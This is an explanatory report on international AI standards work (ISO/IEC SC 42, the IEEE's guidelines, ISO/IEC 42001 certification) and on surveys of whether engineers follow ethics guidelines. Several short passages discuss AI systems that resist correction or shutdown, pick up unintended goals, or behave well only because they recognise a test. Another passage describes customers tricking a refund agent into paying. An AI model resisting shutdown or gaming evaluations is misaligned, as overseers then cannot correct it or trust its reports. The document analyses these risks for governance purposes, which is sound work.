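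SC 42 gave some attention to general AI. Its vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines artificial general intelligence as an AI system that handles "a broad range of tasks" with satisfactory performance. A note adds that people often use the term to mean a system that can do every task a human can.

The weaker definition soon became awkward because ChatGPT, which appeared four months after the standard, arguably already counted as general AI under the committee's wording. It could write letters, explain tax rules and fix computer code well enough for millions of people to use it. Meeting the definition imposed no duties, because a vocabulary does not set requirements for the things it defines. The comparison of general and narrow AI takes up less than one of the standard's roughly sixty pages.

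The standard defines autonomy more strictly than most people do. An autonomous system can change its own goal, or the area it is meant to work in, without outside control. By this definition, a self-driving taxi that only follows its passengers' instructions is automated but not autonomous. A system that operates under outside control is "heteronomous", the opposite of autonomous. A controllable system, in which a person or another outside agent can intervene, is therefore heteronomous.

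These distinctions are clear, and what the committee calls an autonomous system is close to what had worried Bostrom. But the distinctions can't keep a system controllable, and a stop button is little help on a robot that isn't corrigible, meaning one that resists being corrected or shut down.

The committee also recognised that people can give a system the wrong goal. In 2020, ISO/IEC listed "improper specification" of what a system should do as a source of risk, along with security threats and bias. The report also had a separate section on the difficulties of specifying AI systems.

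The vocabulary also makes it harder to describe a system that picks up an unintended goal in training. It defines an AI system as one that produces outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives". This fits a system whose makers chose a bad objective better than one with an unintended goal, because no human defined that goal. A company that checks only its own specification will not find it.

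### Two documents on managing risk

In October 2018 SC 42 discussed a German proposal on risk assessment. More than four years later this work produced ISO/IEC 23894, which Europe's standards bodies adopted unchanged as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024). The standard is guidance, so organisations can follow as much of it as they like. SC 42 wrote it as a companion to ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to managing risk, and kept the same order of clauses. On some subjects, including how to carry out the plan and evaluate the results, it just refers readers to ISO 31000.

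This choice brought in ISO 31000's definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so the chance that a new product might sell unexpectedly well counts as a risk. Safety engineers use the word only for possible harm, and ISO/IEC admit that the difference often causes confusion. The definition also affects whose interests come first, because the process starts from the objectives of the organisation doing the assessment. Those objectives can include protecting other people, and the guidance says that AI may affect more people than an organisation first expects.

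ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, is a management system standard for AI. Unlike 23894, it sets requirements, so an organisation can be certified to it. SC 42 designed it to fit alongside ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company with those certificates can reuse much of its paperwork and many of its routines. 42001 also overlaps a good deal with 23894. According to the contents list from Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), it has an annex of objectives and risk sources, with the same seven risk sources as 23894.

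### An agent that pays refunds

Suppose an online kitchenware shop wants to use a customer service agent built on a language model. The agent would read customers' messages, look up their orders and pay refunds. The shop gets 10,000 refund requests a month, averaging $40 each.

The shop begins with the context. It adds the agent to its inventory of AI systems, a record that ISO and IEC recommend keeping. It looks at consumer law, its contract with the model's supplier, and what customers expect. It also considers whether its own staff understand the technology, and whether they will forget how to handle refunds once the agent does most of them.

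At this stage the shop also sets its risk criteria. The directors are willing to lose some money in return for faster service. The managers turn this into a limit of $6,000 a month, on average, for losses from mistaken and fraudulent payments.

Next, the managers identify risks by working through the objectives and sources of risk that ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* lists from the standard. One source is the level of automation, and this agent would pay out money without anyone's approval. Another is machine learning, since a customer might type something that tricks the model into paying. Under the system's life cycle, they note that the supplier could update the model and change its behaviour. Under hardware, they note that a payment server might stop responding and the agent might pay twice.

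They also find that one of their own objectives is badly specified. They had planned to score the agent on customer satisfaction, which would reward it for giving customers money they aren't owed.

The managers then analyze the risks. In a trial, the agent wrongly pays 2% of requests, which would mean 200 mistakes a month and a loss of $8,000. The managers also guess there is a 5% chance each month that a trick for fooling the agent will spread online and cost $100,000 before anybody notices. That adds $5,000 to the average monthly loss. The total of $13,000 is more than twice the limit, so the shop has to act.

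The agent also wrongly refuses 1% of requests, so 100 customers a month each lose an average of $40. In the shop's accounts, this looks like a monthly saving of $4,000. But 42001 requires the shop to assess the system's impact on people outside the organisation as well. According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, this assessment must cover the system's intended use and any "foreseeable misuse".

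When the managers do this, they find that a fifth of requests come from people writing in a second language. The agent wrongly refuses 3% of those requests and only 0.5% of the others. People writing in a second language therefore make up 60 of the 100 customers it wrongly refuses. Managers who looked only at the shop's losses could easily have missed this.

To treat the risks, the shop could keep the agent away from refunds, buy insurance, add safeguards or accept the losses. It decides that an employee must approve every refund above $100. These refunds are a tenth of the requests but half of the money, so if the employee catches every mistake among them, ordinary mistakes will cost $4,000 instead of $8,000. The shop also caps the agent's payments at $20,000 a day and has someone look for unusual patterns every morning. A new trick could then cost about $20,000 rather than $100,000, or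 $1,000 a month on average. The expected loss is now $5,000, within the limit. The shop also replaces the satisfaction score with one for correct decisions and lets customers appeal to a person.

The daily cap is worth more than this calculation suggests because it helps even when the estimate is wrong, which is particularly valuable for a new technology. The 5% was a guess, and ISO/IEC warn that historical information about AI can be scarce. If the real chance is 50%, the average loss will be over the limit even with the cap, but the shop will find out after losing $20,000 and can then switch the agent off.

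Before the agent goes live, the shop compares its safeguards with the reference list in 42001, which has 38 controls in nine sections, according to Advisera's *What is ISO 42001?*. The shop must justify any control it leaves out. An authorized manager then approves the plan and formally accepts the remaining risk.

Once the agent is running, the shop checks a sample of its decisions every week and repeats the trial whenever the supplier updates the model. According to a summary of the requirements from ISO/IEC, it must also carry out internal audits and management reviews, and correct any problems it finds. For example, an internal auditor might discover that the employee approves 60 large refunds in ten minutes, which is too fast to read them. The shop would have to fix this, perhaps with a second employee or a lower daily total, and check that the fix had worked.

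If the shop wants a certificate, an outside auditor looks for evidence that the shop has risk criteria, that it carried out the assessments, that the right person accepted the remaining risk, and that people do what the plan says. A shop with an excellent agent would still fail if it had no records.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

If the directors had set the limit at $60,000 a month instead of $6,000, the shop could have accepted the expected loss of $13,000 without an approval step for large refunds or a daily cap, and still have followed the process. ISO/IEC leave an organisation's "risk appetite", the amount of risk it is willing to take, to its governing body, which delegates the detailed decisions to managers. The shop also chooses how to estimate likelihoods, which safeguards to use, and which of its activities the certificate will cover. Under 42001 it must examine how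 wrongful refusals affect customers, but the standard sets no limit that would make 1% too many, or 3% for one group unfair.

There are good reasons for this. SC 42 was writing for every organisation that uses AI, and an error rate that is fine for kitchenware refunds would be unacceptable for cancer scans. National delegations probably would not have agreed on numbers for each use. If a society wants a firm limit, it can set one by law, and the shop has to take relevant law into account. Even a limit that the shop picks for itself does some good if the shop sets it before seeing the results, because managers who have already seen them will be tempted to call them acceptable.

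The arrangement works best when the organisation bears the losses itself. The shop has much more reason to stop paying refunds by mistake than to stop refusing them by mistake, because it keeps the money when it refuses. The two firms and the river filter presented the same problem, and a process that lets each firm choose its own tolerance for pollution doesn't solve it.

A developer of very capable AI is in a similar position with much more at stake. It earns the revenue from a powerful system, while any disaster would mostly hurt other people. It could list loss of control as a risk, judge it extremely unlikely and accept it. An auditor would have trouble objecting, since there is no record of past cases to base a better estimate on. The process would at least make the developer write down its estimate, which employees and auditors could then dispute. The process would be more useful if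 the developer also had to publish the estimate.

### Functional safety for learned systems

Functional safety engineers work with numerical limits, and SC 42 wanted to know whether their methods could cover AI. It approved a project to study this in April 2020 and worked with the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, the parent standard for functional safety. The result, TR 5469, came out in January 2024. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the project covers three ways AI and safety functions can be related.

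The hospital's delivery robot could involve all three. Its brakes might depend on a neural network that recognises people in camera images, which puts AI inside the safety function. AI might control its navigation while a conventional safety function, a simple bumper switch, cuts the power whenever the robot touches something. Or its makers might use a language model to write the brake software, so that AI helps to design the safety function but isn't part of it.

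The bumper switch is the easiest to justify because an engineer can test it, count its failures and calculate how often it will fail, without understanding the neural network. The shop's daily payment cap works the same way. But this approach only works where a simple physical or numerical limit separates safe from dangerous behaviour. A bumper switch can't detect whether the robot is carrying the wrong medicine, and a payment cap can't detect an unfair refusal.

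A neural network inside the safety function is much harder to assess, because there may be no complete description of a "person" to check it against. Engineers could rely on testing instead, but even the lowest grade in IEC 61508 for continuous use requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. To be 95% confident of this from testing alone, they would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, which is 34 years for one robot or about four months for a hundred. The strictest grade would take a thousand times as long. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test, and retraining the network could invalidate it.

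TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can show that it is safe. In the first, they can apply existing functional safety standards directly. A small decision tree that a person can read in full might qualify. In the second, existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and methods for showing that it has them. In the third, they can't identify such properties and methods. An engineer can therefore conclude that there is no accepted way to show that a system is safe for a particular job, which risk management doesn't usually allow for so openly.

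But TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can't require anyone to act on that conclusion. In April 2023 SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a document with requirements. By September 2024 a joint group with the IEC's functional safety experts was working on the document, which had three parts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024).

The other document in this line is TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems, published in April 2024. It is a technical specification, which ISO and the IEC use when a subject is still developing or they can't yet agree on a full standard. It covers how an operator can observe a system's state, how control passes from the system to a person, what resources this takes, and how to test that it works.

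For the hospital robot, such a test could have a nurse take over by pressing a button while the designers check how long the robot takes to stop, whether it reports correctly that it has stopped, and what happens if the nurse lets go halfway through. Handing over too quickly can also be dangerous. A robot on a ramp has to keep its brakes on until the nurse has hold of it. The refund agent needs something similar, because an employee who takes over a conversation must be able to see which payments the agent has already started.

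These problems are real, and engineers can solve many of them without a theory of a system's goals. But these tests have the same weakness as timing a shutdown with a stopwatch, since a capable system might behave well only because it recognises the test. Its reports about its own state would be suspect for the same reason, so engineers would have to measure it from outside. In 2024 nobody had a reliable test of a learned system's goals for SC 42 to write into a specification.

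## Why did the risks of very capable AI drop out of the committees' work?

Strictly speaking, only the IEEE dropped the subject. Its 2016 and 2017 drafts each had a chapter on very capable AI, but the 2019 first edition left it out, officially "for timing reasons". ISO, the IEC and the ITU had never made the subject a project of its own. SC 42 came closest with two documents, its 2020 report on trustworthiness and its 2022 vocabulary. At the ITU, speakers raised the risks, while the focus groups worked on phone networks, medicine and cars.

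The IEEE's formal standards projects left the subject out too. In his April report, Cihon listed the AI projects under way in January 2019 at the IEEE and SC 42, and none was about very capable AI. The two IEEE projects he recommended to researchers with long-term concerns covered transparency and fail-safe design.

The direct loss was therefore about ten pages of voluntary advice and any standard that might have been based on it. A standard could have covered only part of the advice, such as the review boards and the events that trigger a special review, because nobody could have audited corrigibility.

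At least five explanations are plausible for why no standard on the risks of very capable AI appeared: few safety researchers took part in the committees, the consensus rules favoured settled practice, the bodies wanted to stay neutral, no buyer or regulator was asking for one, and nobody knew how to measure what it would have required. Several of these could be true at once. If the main reason was that researchers stayed away, a handful of volunteers might have changed the outcome, but more volunteers would not have helped much if the main obstacle was measurement.

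### Cihon's case for joining the committees

Cihon made the period's main argument for taking part in standards work. He feared that governments would compete for AI companies by keeping regulation light, and that laboratories racing each other would neglect safety. He favoured international standards because the institutions already existed, the United States and China both wanted to use them, and experts drafted the text. Researchers who join a working group help write the standard, which gives them more direct influence than testifying to a parliament, where they may have no effect on the law.

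Cihon thought standards could help rival developers trust each other. Suppose two laboratories keep their most advanced systems secret, and each suspects the other of careless testing. Publishing everything would let each check the other's testing, but could spread dangerous technology. If both follow the same testing standard and an auditor confirms it, each learns how careful its rival is without learning how its rival's system works. He also hoped that a modest first agreement would make later ones easier. One of his precedents was the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a framework that led to the much stricter Montreal Protocol.

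Standards also make it cheaper to build and sell AI across borders, so they could speed up the race he was worried about. Cihon replied that the committees were already writing standards with this effect and would continue whether or not safety researchers joined them.

Cihon had more trouble explaining how a safety standard would spread. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. But the rules cover only products and the processes for making them, not fundamental research, and governments rarely litigate over them. Cihon counted some 25,000 notices of national measures and only six disputes. He also did not expect market forces to spread a standard for how a laboratory does its research, the activity he most wanted to influence.

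He recommended that leading laboratories hire or train people who understand standards work, and that researchers join the national committees that send experts to SC 42. He also recommended that the Partnership on AI become a liaison organisation, which cannot vote but can propose standards, comment on drafts and nominate experts. He added that researchers could write a standard elsewhere and submit it to ISO when it was ready, as had happened with the C programming language and Adobe's PDF format.

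Cihon sketched two standards he wanted. Under one, researchers would fill in a checklist before an experiment, recording exactly what the system was meant to do, how they had made it robust and how they would check it. The software for training a model could require these answers before running. Later versions might require certification for the riskiest projects and monitoring of who was using large amounts of computing hardware. The other standard would set a uniform way to measure the capabilities of AI systems, much as ISO's greenhouse gas standards let countries and companies compare emissions. For the content of a safety standard, Cihon pointed in a footnote to "Concrete Problems" and the papers cited in the IEEE's 2017 chapter, so at least one reader had wanted to turn the chapter's material into a standard.

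Cihon's case is persuasive about what a standard could do but weaker about who would follow it, and he left the strategy for creating outside pressure mostly to future research. He was also a little optimistic about how quickly standards are developed. In the July 2019 United Nations University article *AI & Global Governance*, he wrote that a standard normally takes no more than four years. SC 42's guidance on risk management took slightly longer, and the IEEE's fail-safe standard took seven years.

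### What came of his advice

The Partnership on AI did become a liaison to SC 42, though it may have applied for its own reasons. In December 2020 ISO listed it as one of eight outside organisations with that status, alongside Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. By June 2026 ISO's list had grown to 25 organisations, none of which specialises in the risks of very capable AI.

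Outside work is also reaching the committees. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has been contributing its methods to ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to implementing the management system standard 42001. The work covers testing throughout the life of an AI system, which is useful but quite different from Cihon's checklist for researchers.

Large companies also became more involved. In 2019 Cihon found that Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and that none sat on the British one. By January 2025 the British committee included Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). Cihon's report probably had little to do with the change. The EU had passed its AI Act by then, and standards for it would affect what these companies could sell.

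Nobody appears to have taken the research checklist to SC 42. Five years after Cihon's report, Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that standards bodies had mostly worked on terminology and AI in general rather than on the safety of the most capable systems.

### Who took part

Few committees publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public pages for members of the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act. It found 143 people and compared them with the published lists of some national committees.

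| Committee | Companies and consultants | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI committee, 143 people identified | 55% | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| French AI committee | Over half | 18% | 4% |
| British AI committee, 89 members | Over half | About 20% | 2 people |
| ISO committees in general, 2004 study | Half | Under 10% | 3% |

The European figures are rough because the count relied on people mentioning their role online, and the European Commission put the true membership at more than 200. The count gives no separate share for government officials, and it describes a European committee in 2025 rather than the IEEE and SC 42 several years earlier. People who had sat on both the European committee and SC 42 told the group that large companies were even more dominant at SC 42, but no recent count confirms this.

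The IEEE's membership looks more mixed. According to IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* page, the committee responsible for its projects on language models and AI agents includes employees of Alibaba, Huawei and China Telecommunications Corporation, as well as academics and people who represent only themselves.

Membership lists understate the advantage of large companies, because many members do little. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the text. A multinational can also join the national committee of every country where it has an office. One expert described realising, after people from seven countries made very similar points in a meeting, that "they all have the same line manager".

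The fees are a nuisance but not prohibitive. In 2019 the American committee charged members between several hundred and several thousand dollars a year. Buying the fourteen AI standards that ISO had published by summer 2022 cost about $2,500, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Experts usually pay for their own travel too. The time required is a bigger obstacle. A trade union representative on the European committee called the work a full-time job, and an expert from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents.

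These costs could easily keep out a small charity, but they don't explain why well-funded AI laboratories were absent. Those laboratories seem to have thought that formal standards could wait. Cihon noted that OpenAI's charter mentioned sharing standards research only in connection with a future when the company would publish less. The Partnership on AI was working on best practices instead of standards.

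If only five people wrote the text, one or two safety researchers could have influenced it a great deal. Giving a tenth of their working time to a four-year project would have taken about five months from each person's research. In hindsight that looks like a small loss, although the trade unionist's experience suggests that a tenth would not have been enough.

Low participation can't be the whole explanation. The IEEE's committee on very capable AI consisted largely of safety researchers, yet it produced no standards project. Google, which owned DeepMind, had a seat on the American committee in 2019, but the risks of very capable AI still didn't get onto SC 42's agenda. Cihon suspected that the standards staff of large firms concentrated on products, so DeepMind's safety researchers may never have heard about the meetings.

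### Consensus, neutrality and demand

There is no sign that anyone formally proposed a standard on very capable AI, so the consensus rules had nothing to block, though they may have discouraged people from proposing one. As Fort points out, ISO and the IEC do not set their own agenda. They take up work when members show a need for it by approving a proposal, so a subject without a sponsor never reaches a vote.

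Consensus helps explain why the documents that appeared were mild. An expert who had worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry lobbying had often kept SC 42's texts to recommendations, since requirements "cost industry a lot of money". That would explain a weak standard on very capable AI, but not the lack of any document. SC 42 published technical reports on ethics and on neural networks, so it could probably have approved a survey of the risks of very capable AI if somebody had offered to write one.

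The wish to stay neutral works best as an explanation for the IEEE, which dropped its chapter on autonomous weapons along with the one on very capable AI. But the IEEE also dropped its chapter on extended reality, which was uncontroversial. The explanation is weaker for ISO, because its management board soon gave way when SC 42's delegates asked to work on societal concerns. An institution determined to avoid controversy would have held out longer.

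Lack of demand explains more of the record. Mobile operators wanted machine learning that would not bring down their networks. Hospitals needed a way to compare diagnostic software, and carmakers expected to face regulators after a crash. In 2019 nobody was selling very capable AI, so no customers were asking for it to be certified. Governments were not asking either. That August the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named nine areas in which AI needed standards. These included safety and risk management, but very capable AI was not a separate area.

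A later dispute suggests that a regulator's request can make people read an existing definition more critically. SC 42 had adopted ISO's definition of risk, which lets an organisation weigh possible harm to other people against its own opportunities. According to the expert who had worked on both committees, nobody at SC 42 challenged this until the European committee had to write standards for the AI Act, which is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission later confirmed that the two ideas of risk did not match. This is one anonymous account of one dispute, but it fits Cihon's view that standards need outside pressure when the market has no use for them.

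### Nothing to measure, and the danger of starting too early

Even a keen buyer in 2019 could not have specified how safe a very capable system had to be. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for regulating the most advanced models, noted that the field still lacked a robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) said that the evaluation of generative AI was at an early stage and predicted that good standards would take many years.

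Without a way to measure safety, committees can't write a performance standard, but they can still write a management system standard like ISO/IEC 42001. A rule about review boards doesn't require a safety score, and neither does Cihon's checklist, so the lack of measurements is a poor explanation for the missing procedures, though it is a good one for the missing tests.

Some people would say that leaving out the procedures was also right. In *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), NIST warned that premature standards may not reflect the state of a technology and can hold back innovation. It doubted that there was yet enough science to write provisions on ethical and societal issues. In *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), it said more strongly that a standard that tries to get ahead of the science may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". The Business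 Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, agreed that scientists should fill the gaps before committees write standards. Its members would bear the cost of any requirements, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The IEEE's chapter shows how this could have happened. The committee was thinking of systems that maximise an objective function. If the IEEE had published a standard in 2019 requiring developers to write down each system's objective function and list the ways it could go wrong, the developer of a language model could have written "predict the next word" and added a few remarks about bad predictions. Readers would have learned almost nothing about whether the finished model might deceive its users or help someone make a weapon. The standard could have stayed active until 2029, and companies would have had a certificate to show anyone who asked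 for something better.

A committee can avoid this by writing in general terms, but then readers may not know what to do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes the same choice seven years later. Standards-writers must either revise detailed requirements as fast as the technology changes or refer vaguely to "best practices", which gives users and auditors little guidance.

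NIST's 2019 plan also warned that a standard can come too late, when companies have already built their systems another way and have the market power to ignore it. The IEEE's committee had made a similar point about the C language.

On balance, the objection justifies leaving out detailed requirements for how to build or test very capable AI, but it is a much less convincing reason for publishing nothing. A technical report contains no requirements, so it is unlikely to entrench a bad practice, and it could have given later committees a list of problems to start from. A rule that laboratories write down what they expect before an experiment would also be unlikely to become outdated.

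### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be the IEEE reviewers' comments on the missing chapter. If the reviewers said the ideas were immature, that would support the explanation based on measurement. If they asked the committee to avoid controversy, that would support the one based on neutrality. If the committee never sent a final text, the cause was that a few busy people had run out of time. At SC 42, the equivalent evidence would be a proposal on very capable AI that failed in a ballot or never reached one.

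In June 2019 the IEEE authorised its project on machines that imitate empathy. Such a standard had no obvious large buyer at the time, and there was no obvious accepted way to measure the harm, yet the project went ahead because people were willing to write it. Individuals can start and staff a project at the IEEE, so work on very capable AI probably stalled there for lack of a group of volunteers with a specific standard in mind. The researchers on the 2016 committee had the knowledge, but they had written mostly research goals. At ISO, volunteers would also have needed the support of national bodies, and few countries would have had a reason to help without a market or a regulator behind the proposal.

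Events since 2022 offer limited evidence about the cause, because demand, testing methods and the number of safety researchers all grew at about the same time. If SC 42 took up the subject now, any of the three could be the reason. A rejection would be more informative. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) suggests eventually taking AI companies' own safety policies to SC 42. If such a proposal had willing experts, workable tests and interested regulators behind it and still failed, that would justify putting much more of the blame on the consensus rules than the record so far does.

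## Did companies and engineers follow the early guidelines?

There is little evidence that *Ethically Aligned Design* changed how companies build AI, and some indirect evidence that it did not. The evidence is indirect because researchers have mostly asked engineers about AI ethics in general, not about the IEEE's guidelines. It is easier to see which companies have adopted the later management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, because they tend to announce their certificates.

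### Interviews and surveys

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) is the study most closely linked to the guidelines. The researchers, from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. Two companies had fewer than 25 employees, and the largest, a consultancy, had more than 100,000. The researchers built the interviews around ideas that the IEEE's guidelines share with academic work, such as transparency and accountability. They mostly avoided the word "ethics" and asked practical questions, such as whether anyone could trace a design decision back to the person who made it.

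When asked directly, all six people said it was useful for their organisation to take ethics into account, but that their AI development practices did not do so.

The companies did some of what the IEEE wanted developers to do, but the interviewees did not think of it as ethics. All five companies worried about whether their own developers could understand their systems, and three had acted on this, for example by spending time studying the training data. A healthcare company had removed some of its product's functions to make it more predictable. One interviewee avoided the word "ethics" because everybody understands it differently.

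The developers interviewed also thought that users were ultimately responsible for staying safe but had little need to know how the systems worked. Vakkuri and colleagues noted that these views were hard to reconcile. A factory worker can hardly judge a system's suggestions if nobody has explained how it produces them.

The researchers do not report asking whether anyone had read *Ethically Aligned Design*, so the companies may have ignored it or never heard of it. They blamed the gap between principles and practice on a lack of tools, since guidelines offered little help with applying the principles. IEEE 7000, a method for applying them, was still two years away.

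The same team then ran a much larger survey. *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 249 people at 211 software companies, about half of them Finnish and a quarter American. Of these companies, 48% had a plan for what to do if their system behaved unexpectedly, and 34% had already had problems of that kind. Just over half thought nobody could misuse their system. 39% of respondents skipped a question about liability or didn't know the answer.

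The researchers had planned to measure how much more AI companies knew about AI ethics than other software companies. But the 106 companies that developed AI gave much the same answers as the rest. The researchers concluded that AI ethics guidelines seemed to have had no notable impact on practice.

This is a reasonable inference, because guidelines written for AI developers should have made AI developers stand out. But the survey was not a direct test, because it covered general principles and did not measure knowledge of the IEEE's text. It also could not show whether the AI companies had improved since 2016. The first edition had been out for only about a year when the article appeared, which gave companies little time to change their procedures.

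Two later surveys of about 100 people each also asked about AI ethics in general. Between September 2021 and April 2022, Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, asked 99 AI practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries for their views on a list of principles and obstacles taken from earlier research. The study mentions the IEEE's guidelines only as background. Transparency ranked as the most important principle, with 78% support, and 82% agreed that a lack of ethical knowledge was an obstacle. The survey measured people's opinions, which may have little connection to what they do at work.

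Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in the Age of AI*, surveyed 100 practitioners, most of them with two years' experience or less. Just over half said they were reasonably or very familiar with AI ethics. The researchers used the Australian government's list of principles, not the IEEE's, to find out which principles the practitioners knew.

Their most useful question was where people had learned about the subject. The most common sources were workplace rules (23% of answers) and the news (20%). The options did not include professional bodies. People could add other sources, but the only one anyone added was university.

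The importance of workplace rules complicates all of these studies. If a company's lawyers borrow a rule from *Ethically Aligned Design*, the engineers who follow it may never learn where it came from, and a survey of engineers would miss the influence. But one of the practitioners gave a good reason to doubt that many companies borrow rules this way. Ethical principles are hard to control and audit, the practitioner wrote, so "there is no real incentive to introduce them into the system".

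*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a survey of 414 people in 43 countries, conducted in August and September 2024. About three quarters of the participants had experience of developing AI, and 68% of that group said they always or often considered ethical principles in their work. Around 60% were at least somewhat familiar with each of eight governance initiatives. The paper discusses results only for government texts, such as the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk management framework, so it also doesn't show how many people knew the IEEE's guidelines.

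There may have been some progress between the six people who said "no" in 2019 and the 68% in 2024, but these results don't establish it, because the questions were different and people tend to overrate their own conscientiousness. When Baldwin and colleagues asked managers a more concrete question, only 31 of 60 said their company regularly audited its AI systems for ethics.

Baldwin and colleagues also found that people who knew more about governance initiatives considered ethics more often. Among people with similar experience and knowledge of ethical principles, each extra point of familiarity on a five-point scale was associated with about a quarter of a point more on the scale for considering ethics. The researchers concluded that this knowledge "drives ethical practice". That may be true, but conscientious engineers are also more likely to read about new regulations.

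A better survey would ask engineers and the people who write their companies' rules whether they had read *Ethically Aligned Design* and what they had changed because of it.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) used an experiment to test whether reading guidelines changes people's decisions, which would be hard to show even with a better survey. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society that has had a code of ethics since 1972 and updated it in 2018.

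The researchers recruited 105 professional software developers and 63 students, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM's code of ethics was central to the company's culture. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then decided what they would do in 11 situations.

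The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations. In one, a developer could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office to finish the work. Among the professionals, 84% of each group chose to stay late. Another situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The published counts imply that 21 professionals in each group (43% of those shown the code and 38% of those not shown it) were willing to write the cheating software. In an announcement by the researchers' university, NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill said that reviewing the code "did not appear to influence" the participants' responses.

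The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of nearly 30 percentage points or more on a question that split people evenly. On a question about collecting users' data, 59% of the professionals with the code chose one option, compared with 46% of those without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a real effect.

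The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general reminder. Vakkuri and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing that the code had no impact on developers' work practices. That claim goes too far, because McNamara and colleagues asked people what they would do and did not observe anyone at work. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others found no effect.

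The result carries over fairly well to *Ethically Aligned Design*, which also depends on persuading its readers. It is much weaker evidence about standards such as IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001, which require an organisation to assign tasks, keep records and check them. A developer who does not remember what 42001 says may still have to complete an impact assessment before a manager will release the product. Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their managers, and the company went ahead anyway. Better-informed engineers might therefore have made no difference, but a procedure that brought in somebody from outside might have.

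In the experiment, none of the 19 students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers suggested that developers may make better decisions when they can connect them to a well-known scandal. But the researchers did not choose at random which students knew the story, and students who follow such news may already have been more careful.

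### Who holds a certificate

Certificates are better evidence than good intentions that a company followed guidelines, because it has to do some work to get one. IEEE announced on 15 November 2021 that the city of Vienna had earned its AI ethics certificate. According to IEEE, the scheme's first real-world test was on a single AI application at Wiener Stadtwerke, a city-owned company that provides transport, energy and burials.

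Vienna is weak evidence of demand, however, because Wiener Stadtwerke had taken part in the certification programme since its first phase (IEEE press release). In 2026 the programme's page still featured a testimonial from a Vienna official (IEEE). There is a registry of certified products, but IEEE's page for the certificate gives no total.

To get the certificate, an applicant writes a "Case for Ethics" explaining how its product meets the relevant criteria. A certifier authorised by IEEE then reviews it along with supporting material. The assessment can cover one or more of transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, so a buyer needs to check which ones it covered.

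Large companies have taken up ISO/IEC 42001 much more visibly. On 25 March 2025 Microsoft announced a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, its AI assistants for office work (Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*), and its compliance page gives the same scope. Microsoft also has a certificate for Security Copilot and for the models it offers through its Azure cloud service, including OpenAI's, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.

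Other holders also sell software to businesses. Salesforce has a certificate that covers its Agentforce agents, its Einstein AI platform and the AI in Slack. Oracle America has one too, and Oracle says it actively helped develop the standard. On 18 December 2025, ServiceNow announced that its AI management system had achieved ISO certification (Elmer (2025), in *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*).

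There is less evidence about the laboratories that build the most capable models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows that Anthropic has been listed under ISO/IEC 42001 in this industry registry since 21 October 2025. Its certificate may be older than the listing.

It is unclear whether OpenAI is certified to ISO 42001. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), last updated in July, shows which products each outside audit covers. It includes the ISO standards for information security and privacy management, but not 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where customers can start a security review, lists four ISO standards, but not 42001 either. However, an anonymous tracker, stackposture, marked OpenAI's certification to 42001 as verified in June 2026.

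These examples don't show how common certification is, because a company that fails an audit or never applies is unlikely to issue a press release about it.

### What a buyer can learn from a certificate

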